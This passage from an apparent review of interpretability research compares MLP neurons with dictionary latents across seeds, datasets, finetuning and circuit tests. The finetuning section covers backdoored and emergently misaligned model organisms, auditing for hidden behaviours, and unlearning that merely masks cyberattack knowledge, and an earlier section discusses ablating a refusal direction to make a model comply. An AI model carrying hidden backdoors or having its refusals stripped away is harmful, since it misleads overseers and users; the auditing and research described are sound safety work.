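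Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across several models, layers, widths and types of autoencoder, they estimated the probability that a latent similar to a given one would reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text.

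They also built synthetic data in which some true features occupied several dimensions. Dictionaries recovered the space these features occupied, but divided it among latents differently on each run. This changes the effect of ablating a single latent. Suppose a feature occupies a plane and its activation is (1, 1). One dictionary has latents along the two axes, both with value 1. Another has a latent along the diagonal, with value 1.41. Ablating the first axis latent leaves (0, 1), while ablating the diagonal latent leaves (0, 0). Ablating all the latents in the plane leaves (0, 0) with either dictionary. The plane is therefore a less arbitrary unit than the single latents in it, much as an attention head is less arbitrary than the dimensions inside it.

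These findings make the 42% figure a much weaker objection to dictionaries. A researcher who ablates the latents with the largest effects will mostly be working with ones that recur, and can check this by training a second dictionary. The findings also suggest that when latents don't recur, the reproducible unit is sometimes a group of them. This counts against the original claim for dictionaries, that their individual latents are the right units of interpretation.

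### Different training text

Training minimises the average error over a body of text, so whether a feature gets a latent depends on how often it occurs in that text. The benefit of representing a direction is roughly its frequency multiplied by its squared length. Suppose a model writes a vector of length 10 when it is about to refuse a request, and one of length 1 for a grammatical pattern that appears on a tenth of all tokens. The benefit of representing the pattern is 0.1 per token. If refusals occur on one token in 100,000, as they might in web text, the benefit of representing them is 0.001, and a dictionary with limited room will leave them out. If they occur on one token in 100, as they might in chat logs, the benefit is 1, which is greater than the pattern's.

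Earlier work had identified a "refusal direction" in chat models, whose removal makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise decline. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues tried to express this direction in terms of latents for a small Qwen chat model. Dictionaries trained on web text gave no sparse and interpretable account of it. A dictionary trained on conversations with chatbots reconstructed it more accurately from fewer latents, and some of those latents worked well for steering the model away from refusing. This was one concept in one small model, but the effect is what the training objective predicts.

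Dependence on training data may be the most serious of the four kinds of variation for safety research. A researcher who finds no latent for a dangerous behaviour can't tell whether the model lacks the behaviour or the dictionary's training text contained no examples of it. Adding examples helps, but the researcher has to guess in advance what the dictionary should find. Every MLP neuron can be inspected without such a guess, though someone still has to recognise which neurons contribute to the behaviour.

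### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Researchers often judge dictionaries by how easily a person or a language model can explain their latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this measure on networks with random weights. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either keeping the trained token embeddings or randomising those too. They also used Pythia's weights from before its first training step. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation across occurrences.

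They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of all these models and sampled 100 latents from each dictionary. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the words highlighted in a text had activated that latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

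Interpretable latents can come from a random network because text is structured. Most words are rare, and a random network gives each word a consistent representation that a dictionary can detect. Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it stayed low because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

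So a high interpretability score is not evidence that a latent represents something the model learned to compute. Latents of trained models may still do so, and Heap and colleagues say that some clearly reflect learned computation. In earlier work, dictionaries trained on chess-playing transformers did considerably better than those trained on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data, whereas a useful word is.

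The random-transformer control is also a problem for researchers who prefer neurons. The neurons of a random transformer are native units with a privileged basis, and ablating any one of them is an exact test of that network, but none of them does anything useful. Whichever unit researchers prefer, they have to show separately that it plays a part in behaviour the model has learned. This requires evidence of its effects on the output as well as a good description of when it fires.

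### Neurons before and after finetuning

Finetuning continues training a finished model on new data, usually to change its behaviour. It starts from the existing weights and keeps the architecture, so the obvious counterpart of neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the neuron at the same position in the finetuned model. Finding it requires no matching algorithm or similarity threshold.

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap used this correspondence to compare each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The finetuned models were "model organisms", trained to have a known fault so that researchers can study it. Some had backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which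 a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't mention it. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons responsible for each trained behaviour and concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They then built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the change in weights, and the neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours.

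Other finetuning experiments support the same conclusion. When a model already had a relevant capability from pretraining, finetuning often added only a thin "wrapper" around it, and pruning a few weights or neurons could restore the original behaviour. If finetuning mostly redirects existing neurons, what researchers learned about a neuron in the base model remains a useful starting point for studying the finetuned one.

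In a second case study, Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that others had put through "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The models' accuracy had dropped towards chance on a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the researchers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

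The neurons helped explain the discrepancy. With the methods that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly than before on cybersecurity text but remained weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the answer without erasing the knowledge. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. With other methods, the model appeared to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end.

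The restoration experiment depends on neurons having a fixed identity, because "restoring" one means returning it to its state in the original model. But the same result shows that a neuron's role can change while its position stays the same. When a neuron fires 100 times more strongly on one subject, a description written for the base model would miss the most important fact about it.

Dictionaries are harder than neurons to carry across finetuning. Applying the base model's dictionary to the finetuned model keeps the latents the same but may leave more reconstruction error. Dictionaries for Mistral-7B still worked well after finetuning, but those for Gemma-2b worked much worse. Training a new dictionary from scratch avoids this problem, but many differences between the two sets of latents may then be due to the random seed. A researcher can instead continue training the old dictionary on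 the finetuned model's activations. Its latents would then keep their places as neurons do, because training starts from the existing weights. Part of the advantage of neurons here therefore comes from this starting point and not from their being part of the model.

Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as practical tools. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without further training or labels. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did. This steering result is evidence against the view that individual neurons are too mixed to be useful. It doesn't prove that a neuron is a faithful unit, since arbitrary directions can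 sometimes steer a model too.

### Whether neurons are any more stable

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that descriptions of neurons also depend on data. Researchers usually describe a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron in the language model BERT can appear to represent one simple concept in one body of text and a different one in another. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons the field moved away from neurons.

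The objection is sound, and it applies equally to latents, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for directions that combine several neurons. Changing the text changes a neuron's description but not the weights that determine when it fires and what it writes, so a researcher can test both descriptions on the same neuron and find a better one that covers both sets of texts. A latent's description also depends on the text used to describe it, but whether the latent exists at all depends on the text used to train the dictionary.

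A second reply is that neurons depend on seeds too. If developers retrained a model from different starting values, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 would do something else. But its neurons would differ because retraining had produced a different model, whereas training a new dictionary on the old model changes only the description. Someone explaining how a particular model produced a particular answer can therefore ignore variation between models, but has to treat variation between dictionaries as a source of error.

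Latents may be better units for other questions, such as what language models in general learn. Answering this requires units that can be recognised from one model to the next, and a neuron's position doesn't help to find a matching neuron in another model. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in separately trained models and took this as a sign that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

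Another defence accepts that no single dictionary is correct. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing latents as useful categories that divide activation space and can themselves be divided further. On this view, "cat" and "Siamese" are both legitimate units, just as a biologist may study a genus or a species, and the right dictionary width depends on the question. Native units also come in several sizes, since a layer contains heads or neurons, and neither level is the only correct one.

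This is a good answer to splitting. It also works for some of the variation between seeds, provided that the latents from each run have the effects their descriptions predict. It doesn't work for absorption, where a latent might fire on words beginning with S except "short" and any other words that have latents of their own. These exceptions come from the dictionary's sparsity penalty, not from describing the model at a coarser or finer grain, and an ablation that relies on the label "starts with S" will give the wrong answer for those words.

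## Circuits built from neurons and circuits built from latents

Shone and Dunlap studied single neurons and small groups. Many behaviours depend on more units than that, so researchers also compare neurons with latents by counting how many of each it takes to reproduce a behaviour. In 2025 Marks and colleagues needed 15 to 100 times as many neurons as latents. A year later Arora and colleagues reported needing about the same number of each. The results differ mainly because the two teams counted different things as neurons and ranked units by importance in different ways.

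### Scoring a circuit

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Completeness uses the same scale, but they ablate the circuit C instead. With m again for the measure of behaviour,

completeness of C = (m with only C ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

In the earlier example, the logit difference was 4 for the whole model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If ablating only the circuit leaves a difference of 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/3.5, or 0.2. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better.

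A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness, or the reverse. If two separate groups of units can each produce the behaviour, either group alone has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, where 0 is perfect, because the other group still produces the behaviour when the first is removed. If a behaviour needs ten steps in a row, a circuit with only one of them has a completeness of 0 but also a faithfulness of 0.

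### The first comparison, and what it counted as neurons

Marks and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each item pairs two sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents", and the model should prefer the matching verb. Harder versions add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should continue with "have".

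Circuits built from latents explained most of the behaviour with about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma, while circuits built from neurons needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it. Ablating a few latents also destroyed the behaviour, whereas doing so with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Human raters found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons.

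These "neurons" were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the symmetry test rules out such coordinates as units. Using only a few coordinates is especially hard in the residual stream, because everything that one layer passes to the next goes through it. A circuit that keeps only a few loses whatever earlier layers wrote to the others.

The comparison with neurons also favored the dictionaries because Marks and colleagues let each reconstruction error enter a circuit as a single node, although in Gemma-2-2B such a node holds 2,304 numbers. They acknowledge that this is unfair, and they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP dictionaries caused a limited loss of faithfulness, but removing those of the residual-stream dictionaries severely reduced the faithfulness that any circuit could reach.

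Even the latent circuits had low faithfulness when they were small enough to label by hand. Marks and colleagues used circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### From integrated gradients to RelP

To find a circuit, researchers rank units by their effect on the behaviour. Ablating every unit in turn would take one run of the model per unit, so they estimate the effects from gradients, which a single backward pass computes for all the units. The simplest method, attribution patching, multiplies a unit's gradient by Δv, the unit's value on the original sentence minus its value on the partner sentence.

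Attribution patching works badly when the gradient changes between the two values being compared. Suppose the behaviour equals v², and v is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. The true difference is 4. The gradient at v = 2 is also 4, so attribution patching multiplies 4 by the change in v, which is 2, and gives 8.

Integrated gradients reduces this error by moving the unit from one value to the other in n small steps and averaging the gradients:

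attribution of v ≈ Δv · (1/n) · Σₖ (gradient at step k)

With ten steps, the gradients in the example run from 0.4 to 4 and average 2.2, so the estimate is 4.4. More steps bring it closer to 4, but each step needs another backward pass. Marks and colleagues used ten steps, as did Arora and colleagues.

Gradients in a deep network have other problems that extra steps may not fix. For example, RMSNorm produces the same output if its whole input doubles, so multiplying each input coordinate by its gradient and adding up the results gives zero, even though all the information in the input passes through the normalisation.

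*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides the output's value among the units that contributed to it. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time. For a model like Llama, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on both sentences and record every unit's value.
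2. Treat three things as constants, fixed at their values on the original sentence: the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation divides, and the factor by which each SiLU scales its input. The model's output on that sentence stays the same, but most of the nonlinearity is gone.
3. Run one backward pass through this simplified model, and halve the gradient wherever a gated MLP multiplies its two inputs together.
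4. Multiply each unit's coefficient by Δv.

Halving the gradients prevents double counting, so the credits for g and u add up to the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with g = 3 and u = 2 has an activation of about 5.7. With the SiLU factor fixed, multiplying either g or u by its full gradient gives 5.7. Without halving, the total credit would therefore be 11.4, and it would double again at each further gated MLP on the path.

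Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it assigns no attribution to a unit that affects the output only by changing those weights.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against the true effects of swapping activations within 100 pairs of sentences from the indirect object task, in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But on a benchmark that uses whole heads and MLP layers of Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report the same average error for RelP and one version of attribution patching.

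Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose which units go into a circuit. They computed faithfulness and completeness by ablating units in the original model, so a poor RelP ranking would produce a worse circuit but would not make its scores wrong.

### About 200 neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four sentence types, they ranked units on 300 sentence pairs, kept the top k, replaced the rest with their mean values, and scored the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. The latents came from Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders.

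Each circuit contains only one kind of unit, so a neuron circuit consists entirely of MLP neurons. The attention heads still operate on the residual stream that remains after the MLPs are ablated. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

Arora and colleagues made two changes to the earlier comparison. The first was to represent neurons by the MLP's hidden values, a privileged basis, instead of by its output coordinates. With nodes ranked by integrated gradients, the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller. A gap of this size is plausible because each neuron in Llama writes a vector with 4,096 coordinates. If most of them matter, preserving one neuron's contribution takes one node among the hidden values but thousands among the outputs. The researchers also found that hidden values had more extreme attribution scores, so a few of them accounted for more of the total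 effect.

This still left neurons somewhat behind latents. The second change was to rank units with RelP. About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped latents for MLP outputs only slightly and did not help latents for the residual stream. This fits Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' finding that RelP did about as well as integrated gradients on latents in Pythia-70M. The earlier ranking method had evidently hurt the results for neurons more than those for latents.

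The result held in several variations. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, hidden values again gave circuits far smaller than those from output coordinates and close in size to those from latents. A dictionary four times as wide made little difference. Arora and colleagues also ranked units on single sentences without a matching sentence for comparison, which is closer to practice because researchers often can't write one for the behaviour they want to explain. In that setting, circuits built from neurons were smaller than those built from any other unit.

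As in the earlier study, reconstruction errors could enter a latent circuit as single nodes. In Llama, each error node holds 4,096 numbers, so comparing circuits with equal node counts favors the latents. On the other hand, the test used sparse autoencoders, and a transcoder is a closer counterpart to an MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared neurons with transcoders directly.

Counting nodes also makes neuron circuits look simpler than they are. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, measuring only direct effects. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8, which is too many to read in a diagram. They list the difficulty of interpreting so many neurons as a limitation of their method.

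Individual neurons in the circuits were often interpretable when inspected. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 4,140 of layer 17 is important at the subject, and it responds to plural nouns in several languages. But an automatic system had described it as responding to "words indicating qualities or categories", and its role became clear only when Arora and colleagues looked at the examples themselves. At the final word, where the model chooses the verb, neurons in the last few layers have most of the effect.

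### Dallas, Texas, Austin

An earlier study used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It found latents for an intermediate step in which the model identifies Texas before producing "Austin". Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They asked 50 questions of this form. For each, they kept the neurons to which RelP attributed at least 0.5% of the model's five highest logits combined. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, because units that are always active carry little information about any particular question. The Dallas question yielded 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that had appeared in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and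 "say Austin".

Finding the same steps in two different models, with two kinds of unit, is good evidence that the steps are real. It is weaker evidence about the individual neurons, because some of the labels fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". The selection also favoured neurons that fitted the expected explanation. The high faithfulness scores on subject-verb agreement don't apply to these 23 neurons.

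To test each group, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way expected from the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The "state" neurons had passed the same attribution threshold as the others, and their descriptions looked just as convincing, so this failure shows that a high attribution score and a sensible description are not enough to establish a neuron's role. The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the failure. The question contains the word "state", so the model may have had the information from other units, or later layers may have compensated. The neurons may also respond to statehood but do something else.

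The best evidence for a single neuron came from the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues scaled neuron 8,079 of layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal activation across all 50 questions. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", as expected if the neuron helped carry out the step from state to capital.

### Latents and neurons on other tests

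Subject-verb agreement is a narrow behaviour, and broader tests have favoured dictionaries. In one, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons above an activation threshold. This test is harder for neurons than finding a circuit for one task, because the few neurons above the threshold must reproduce everything the layers do. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote that the rest of their method could use MLP neurons instead of transcoder latents but, as Arora and colleagues point out, did not report that comparison, which would have shown how much the transcoder contributed.

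In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons and latents on factual knowledge. They gave Gemma 2 models prompts such as "The capital of Flanders is", ablated the units most involved, and measured the proportional drop in the probability of the right answer. Ablating latents in the residual stream after the MLP reduced that probability by about 85%, almost twice as much as ablating neurons. Ablating only the most active latent reduced it by about 60%, three times as much as ablating a single neuron.

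These figures overstate the effect of the latents. Chen and colleagues discarded the reconstruction error when they ablated latents and compared the result with the unmodified model, so the drop in probability includes any damage from the missing error. The neuron ablations did not have this problem. The units also differ in scope, since a latent in the residual stream can represent the combined output of many layers, while a neuron contributes one term to one layer's output. Chen and colleagues also chose the neurons with integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues later found to undervalue neurons.

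Reconstruction error doesn't affect two of their other findings. They had a language model describe each unit and predict its activity. Its predictions correlated with the true activity at about 0.6 for latents, four times the figure for neurons. They also chose five types of fact, such as official languages and employers, and varied the share of a 2,591-fact test set that belonged to those types. The associated latents grew more active as the share rose from zero to 100%, while the associated neurons were active even at zero and their average activity changed little.

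This is good evidence that latents are more selective than the neurons Chen and colleagues examined. It doesn't show which unit is more faithful, because the model may use neurons for general functions. For example, a neuron that promotes the names of countries would be active on many types of fact even though it has only one function.

In their last test, Chen and colleagues trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them by editing MLP weights. Edits based on latents made the models fail on about 70% of reworded questions about the facts, compared with 25% for edits based on neurons. The models also still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after the latent edits, compared with 20% after the neuron edits. But the neuron method set a neuron's whole output vector to zero, while the latent method set only selected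 weights to zero. This finer edit could explain much of the difference, and one could also apply it to neurons.

### What a small circuit establishes

Arora and colleagues' results refute the claim that neurons are too tangled to form small circuits, at least for subject-verb agreement in the models they tested. The results don't settle whether we can infer from a small, faithful circuit that its units are faithful.

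Suppose that n is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and that c is an unrelated quantity, such as whether the text is formal. Two neurons have the activations

a₁ = n + c and a₂ = n − c

A later layer adds the two neurons' activations, a₁ and a₂, to get 2n and uses the result to choose the verb. Another layer subtracts them to get 2c. The circuit made of both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and no neuron circuit for this behaviour can be smaller. But neither neuron represents the subject's number on its own, and changing a₁ alone changes the values of both n and c that later layers compute. A latent that measured (a₁ + a₂)/2 would equal n exactly. The subject-verb test would barely distinguish the two circuits, because both would score perfectly and differ only in size, two neurons versus one latent.

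The example could just as easily favour neurons. If the model stored n in one neuron and c in another, a dictionary might learn latents for n + c and n − c, and a circuit of both latents would score perfectly too. Circuit faithfulness shows that a set of units is sufficient to control the behaviour, and completeness shows that it is necessary. Neither score tests whether the individual units separate the variables in the same way the model does.

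Experiments on single units come closer to testing this, and those by Arora and colleagues had mixed results. Besides the neuron for state capitals, they looked for neurons involved in addition, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution score almost perfectly separated sums with that digit from the rest. A search over many neurons could turn up such patterns by chance, so they also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by other numbers. They found almost none, and the exceptions were for 2 and 5, which divide 10. The last-digit neurons therefore appear to help compute the last digit, although attribution scores only estimate a neuron's effect, which ablation would measure directly.

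The results were different for questions that asked Llama for the opposites of words like "hot" in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons had attribution scores that depended strongly on the language of the question, but none controlled the language of the answer on its own. No neuron represented the idea of an opposite across all the questions either. If Llama has a single variable for the output language, it is a pattern across many neurons.

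## Dictionary features that copy individual neurons

In October 2026 Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLP layers that the transcoders imitate. They found many latents with nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. Comparisons between neuron circuits and latent circuits treat the two as different kinds of unit, but this result shows that the difference is often small.

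### Matching a latent to a neuron

Because a gated neuron has two input directions and a latent only one, Shabalin and Piotrowski had to find a single input direction for each pole. When the gate is well open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g·u. Its gradient with respect to the MLP's input is then

∇a ≈ u·(gate direction) + g·(up direction)

If g and u are similar in size, the gradient points roughly along up + gate when u is positive and along up − gate when u is negative. These two directions are the neuron's "effective encoders". The neuron writes its output vector w at the positive pole and −w at the negative pole.

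For example, if g = 3 and u = 2, and the gate and up directions are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with up + gate. If g = 6 and u = 1, the similarity drops to 0.81, so the approximation gets worse as g and u diverge. In three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient at high activations roughly matched the predicted directions.

A latent counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder is similar to a pole's effective encoder and its decoder direction is similar to the vector that the same neuron writes. The usual threshold is a cosine of 0.7 for each, though some results use 0.6. Chance cannot explain such matches, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a cluster separate from the other latents, with few latents in between.

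A latent copies a neuron closely only if its encoder matches as well as its decoder. In a sample of latents whose decoders closely matched a neuron's output vector, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the neuron's activation to predict when the latent would fire. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The median AUC was 0.998 when the encoders matched very closely, but only about 0.61 when the cosine similarity between the encoders was below 0.5. Even neuron features copy their neurons only loosely. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features fired about a third as often as their neurons ranked among the 32 strongest.

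Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but they fire more than ten times as often as other latents. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they made up 7% of the latents in the later half of the model and 53% of the activations there. Across the 13 transcoders, their share of activations in the later layers ranged from 14% to 59% and was more than half in seven of them. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 38% of the latents in the last third of the layers and at most 33% in the first third.

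### Comparing how the layer responds to small changes

A latent that resembles a neuron might still contribute little to imitating the layer. As the absolute-value example showed, comparing outputs cannot settle how much it contributes. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) produced the failure in that example by repeating one training input that had three coordinates equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a latent that activated on this whole input and output the whole answer, although the layer processes each coordinate separately.

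Olah detects the difference with the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. On the repeated input, raising the first coordinate in the original layer raises only the first output. With the memorising latent alone, it raises all three outputs equally. For these three coordinates the Jacobians are, up to scale,

original layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
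memorising latent: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measure agreement by flattening each matrix into a vector and taking the cosine between the vectors. In the example, this "Jacobian alignment" is 3/(√3·3), or about 0.58, even though both methods give the same output.

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active latent, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could separately calculate it for neuron features and other latents. In Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder and the neuron features alone each had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP, while all the other latents together reached only 0.05. An equal number of the layer's own strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers across six Gemma transcoders.

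The measure gives neurons some advantage by construction, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose four neurons have perpendicular input and output directions and always fire together in equal amounts. One latent that reads and writes along their average directions could reproduce their joint effect exactly. But its alignment with their combined Jacobian would be only 0.5, because the Jacobian also describes how the output would change if the four neurons changed by different amounts, which never happens on real inputs. Olah raises the same concern, arguing that superposition blurs the Jacobian and that a perfect match may not be desirable.

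In this idealised case, a latent that merges n neurons has an alignment of 1/√n, so an alignment of 0.05 would require about 400 neurons. The other latents may represent patterns spread across that many neurons, but it seems more likely that many of them do not reflect the layer's computation.

The test also covers only very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not systematically compare how transcoders and MLPs respond to larger interventions, such as ablating an earlier unit. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is even more limited. In two of them, latents that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This would fit the skipped steps described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

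### Which latents survive retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski next trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vector of the first.

| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring latents | Recurring latents that are neuron features |
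|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

When the dictionary was made about 30 times as wide, the number of recurring latents only slightly more than doubled. In the dictionary with a million latents, that number was close to 20,480, the number of poles in the layer, but only about half of the recurring latents were neuron features.

The results were different for JumpReLU transcoders, whose latents stay at zero until their input passes a learned threshold. In one with 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred, but the dictionary contained only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 latents therefore recurred without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain this group, whose existence contradicts their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

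The evidence from training has a similar limit. In TopK transcoders, the encoders of neuron features moved far from their random starting directions, while those of other latents kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. The directions of many latents therefore depend partly on their random initialization. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that still fired had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

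In a TopK transcoder with 256,000 latents, starting the encoders along neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of encoders with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner and had fewer latents that never fired. Depending on where it starts, training can therefore end with very different sets of latents that imitate the layer about equally well.

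### Addition and line breaks

The clearest intervention concerns addition. Earlier in 2026, Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write strongly into the same space. Among these latents, 63 had decoders closely aligned with one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 were less similar to any of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted each latent's contribution from the real MLP output, which kept the reconstruction error in place.

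| Units removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned latents | 75.2% |
| The 24 other latents | No noticeable change |

Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6% only when all 87 latents were removed, so the drop does not measure the effect of the 63 neuron copies alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 latents as products of incomplete training because removing them alone had no effect. But removing them along with the 63 copies lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the copies alone. The 24 evidently carry part of the signal, which the model can do without only while the rest is intact. Subtracting twice the contribution of the 63 copies also lowered accuracy, to 43.7%, so performance may drop steeply once the signal becomes weak.

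Earlier research found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular positions in a line of text and help determine where the model breaks the line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest latents of this kind followed the activity of one neuron. A much looser search across all layers produced 142 candidates, of which only 27 were neuron features.

### Replacing an MLP with its strongest neurons

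Neuron features account for most of a transcoder's alignment with the MLP, but Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest neurons does worse than using a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski began by confirming this in Gemma 3 4B. They kept the k strongest poles in each layer and set the rest to zero. The KL divergence from the original model was high, and the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. They suspect the cause is the normalisation Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

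They then trained a matrix M and a constant b to correct each layer's pruned output:

ŷ = M·(Σ aᵢ·wᵢ) + b, summed over the neurons kept

The training objective combined reconstruction error with KL divergence. After this correction, pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, and this result held across models. However, the neurons left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did. Adding a linear path from the MLP's input reduced the unexplained variance without improving KL, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on predictions.

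The corrected neurons are not purely native units. Moving M inside the sum gives

ŷ = Σ aᵢ·(M·wᵢ) + b

The model's own weights still produce each activation aᵢ, but training has changed the vector that each neuron writes. In Gemma 3 4B, M adds about 6.6 million learned weights per layer. The experiment shows that the strongest activations contain most of the information needed for the model's predictions, but not that the model can run on those neurons alone.

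Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the transcoders as released, without a comparable correction. Linear adapters, which are a similar correction, were among the corrections that helped Karvonen's sparse autoencoders, so transcoders might catch up if each had its own M. A fair test would correct both sides in the same way.

On another measure, the replacement score, the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for the Gemma 3 models, scored higher than the neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token. The TopK transcoders did not.

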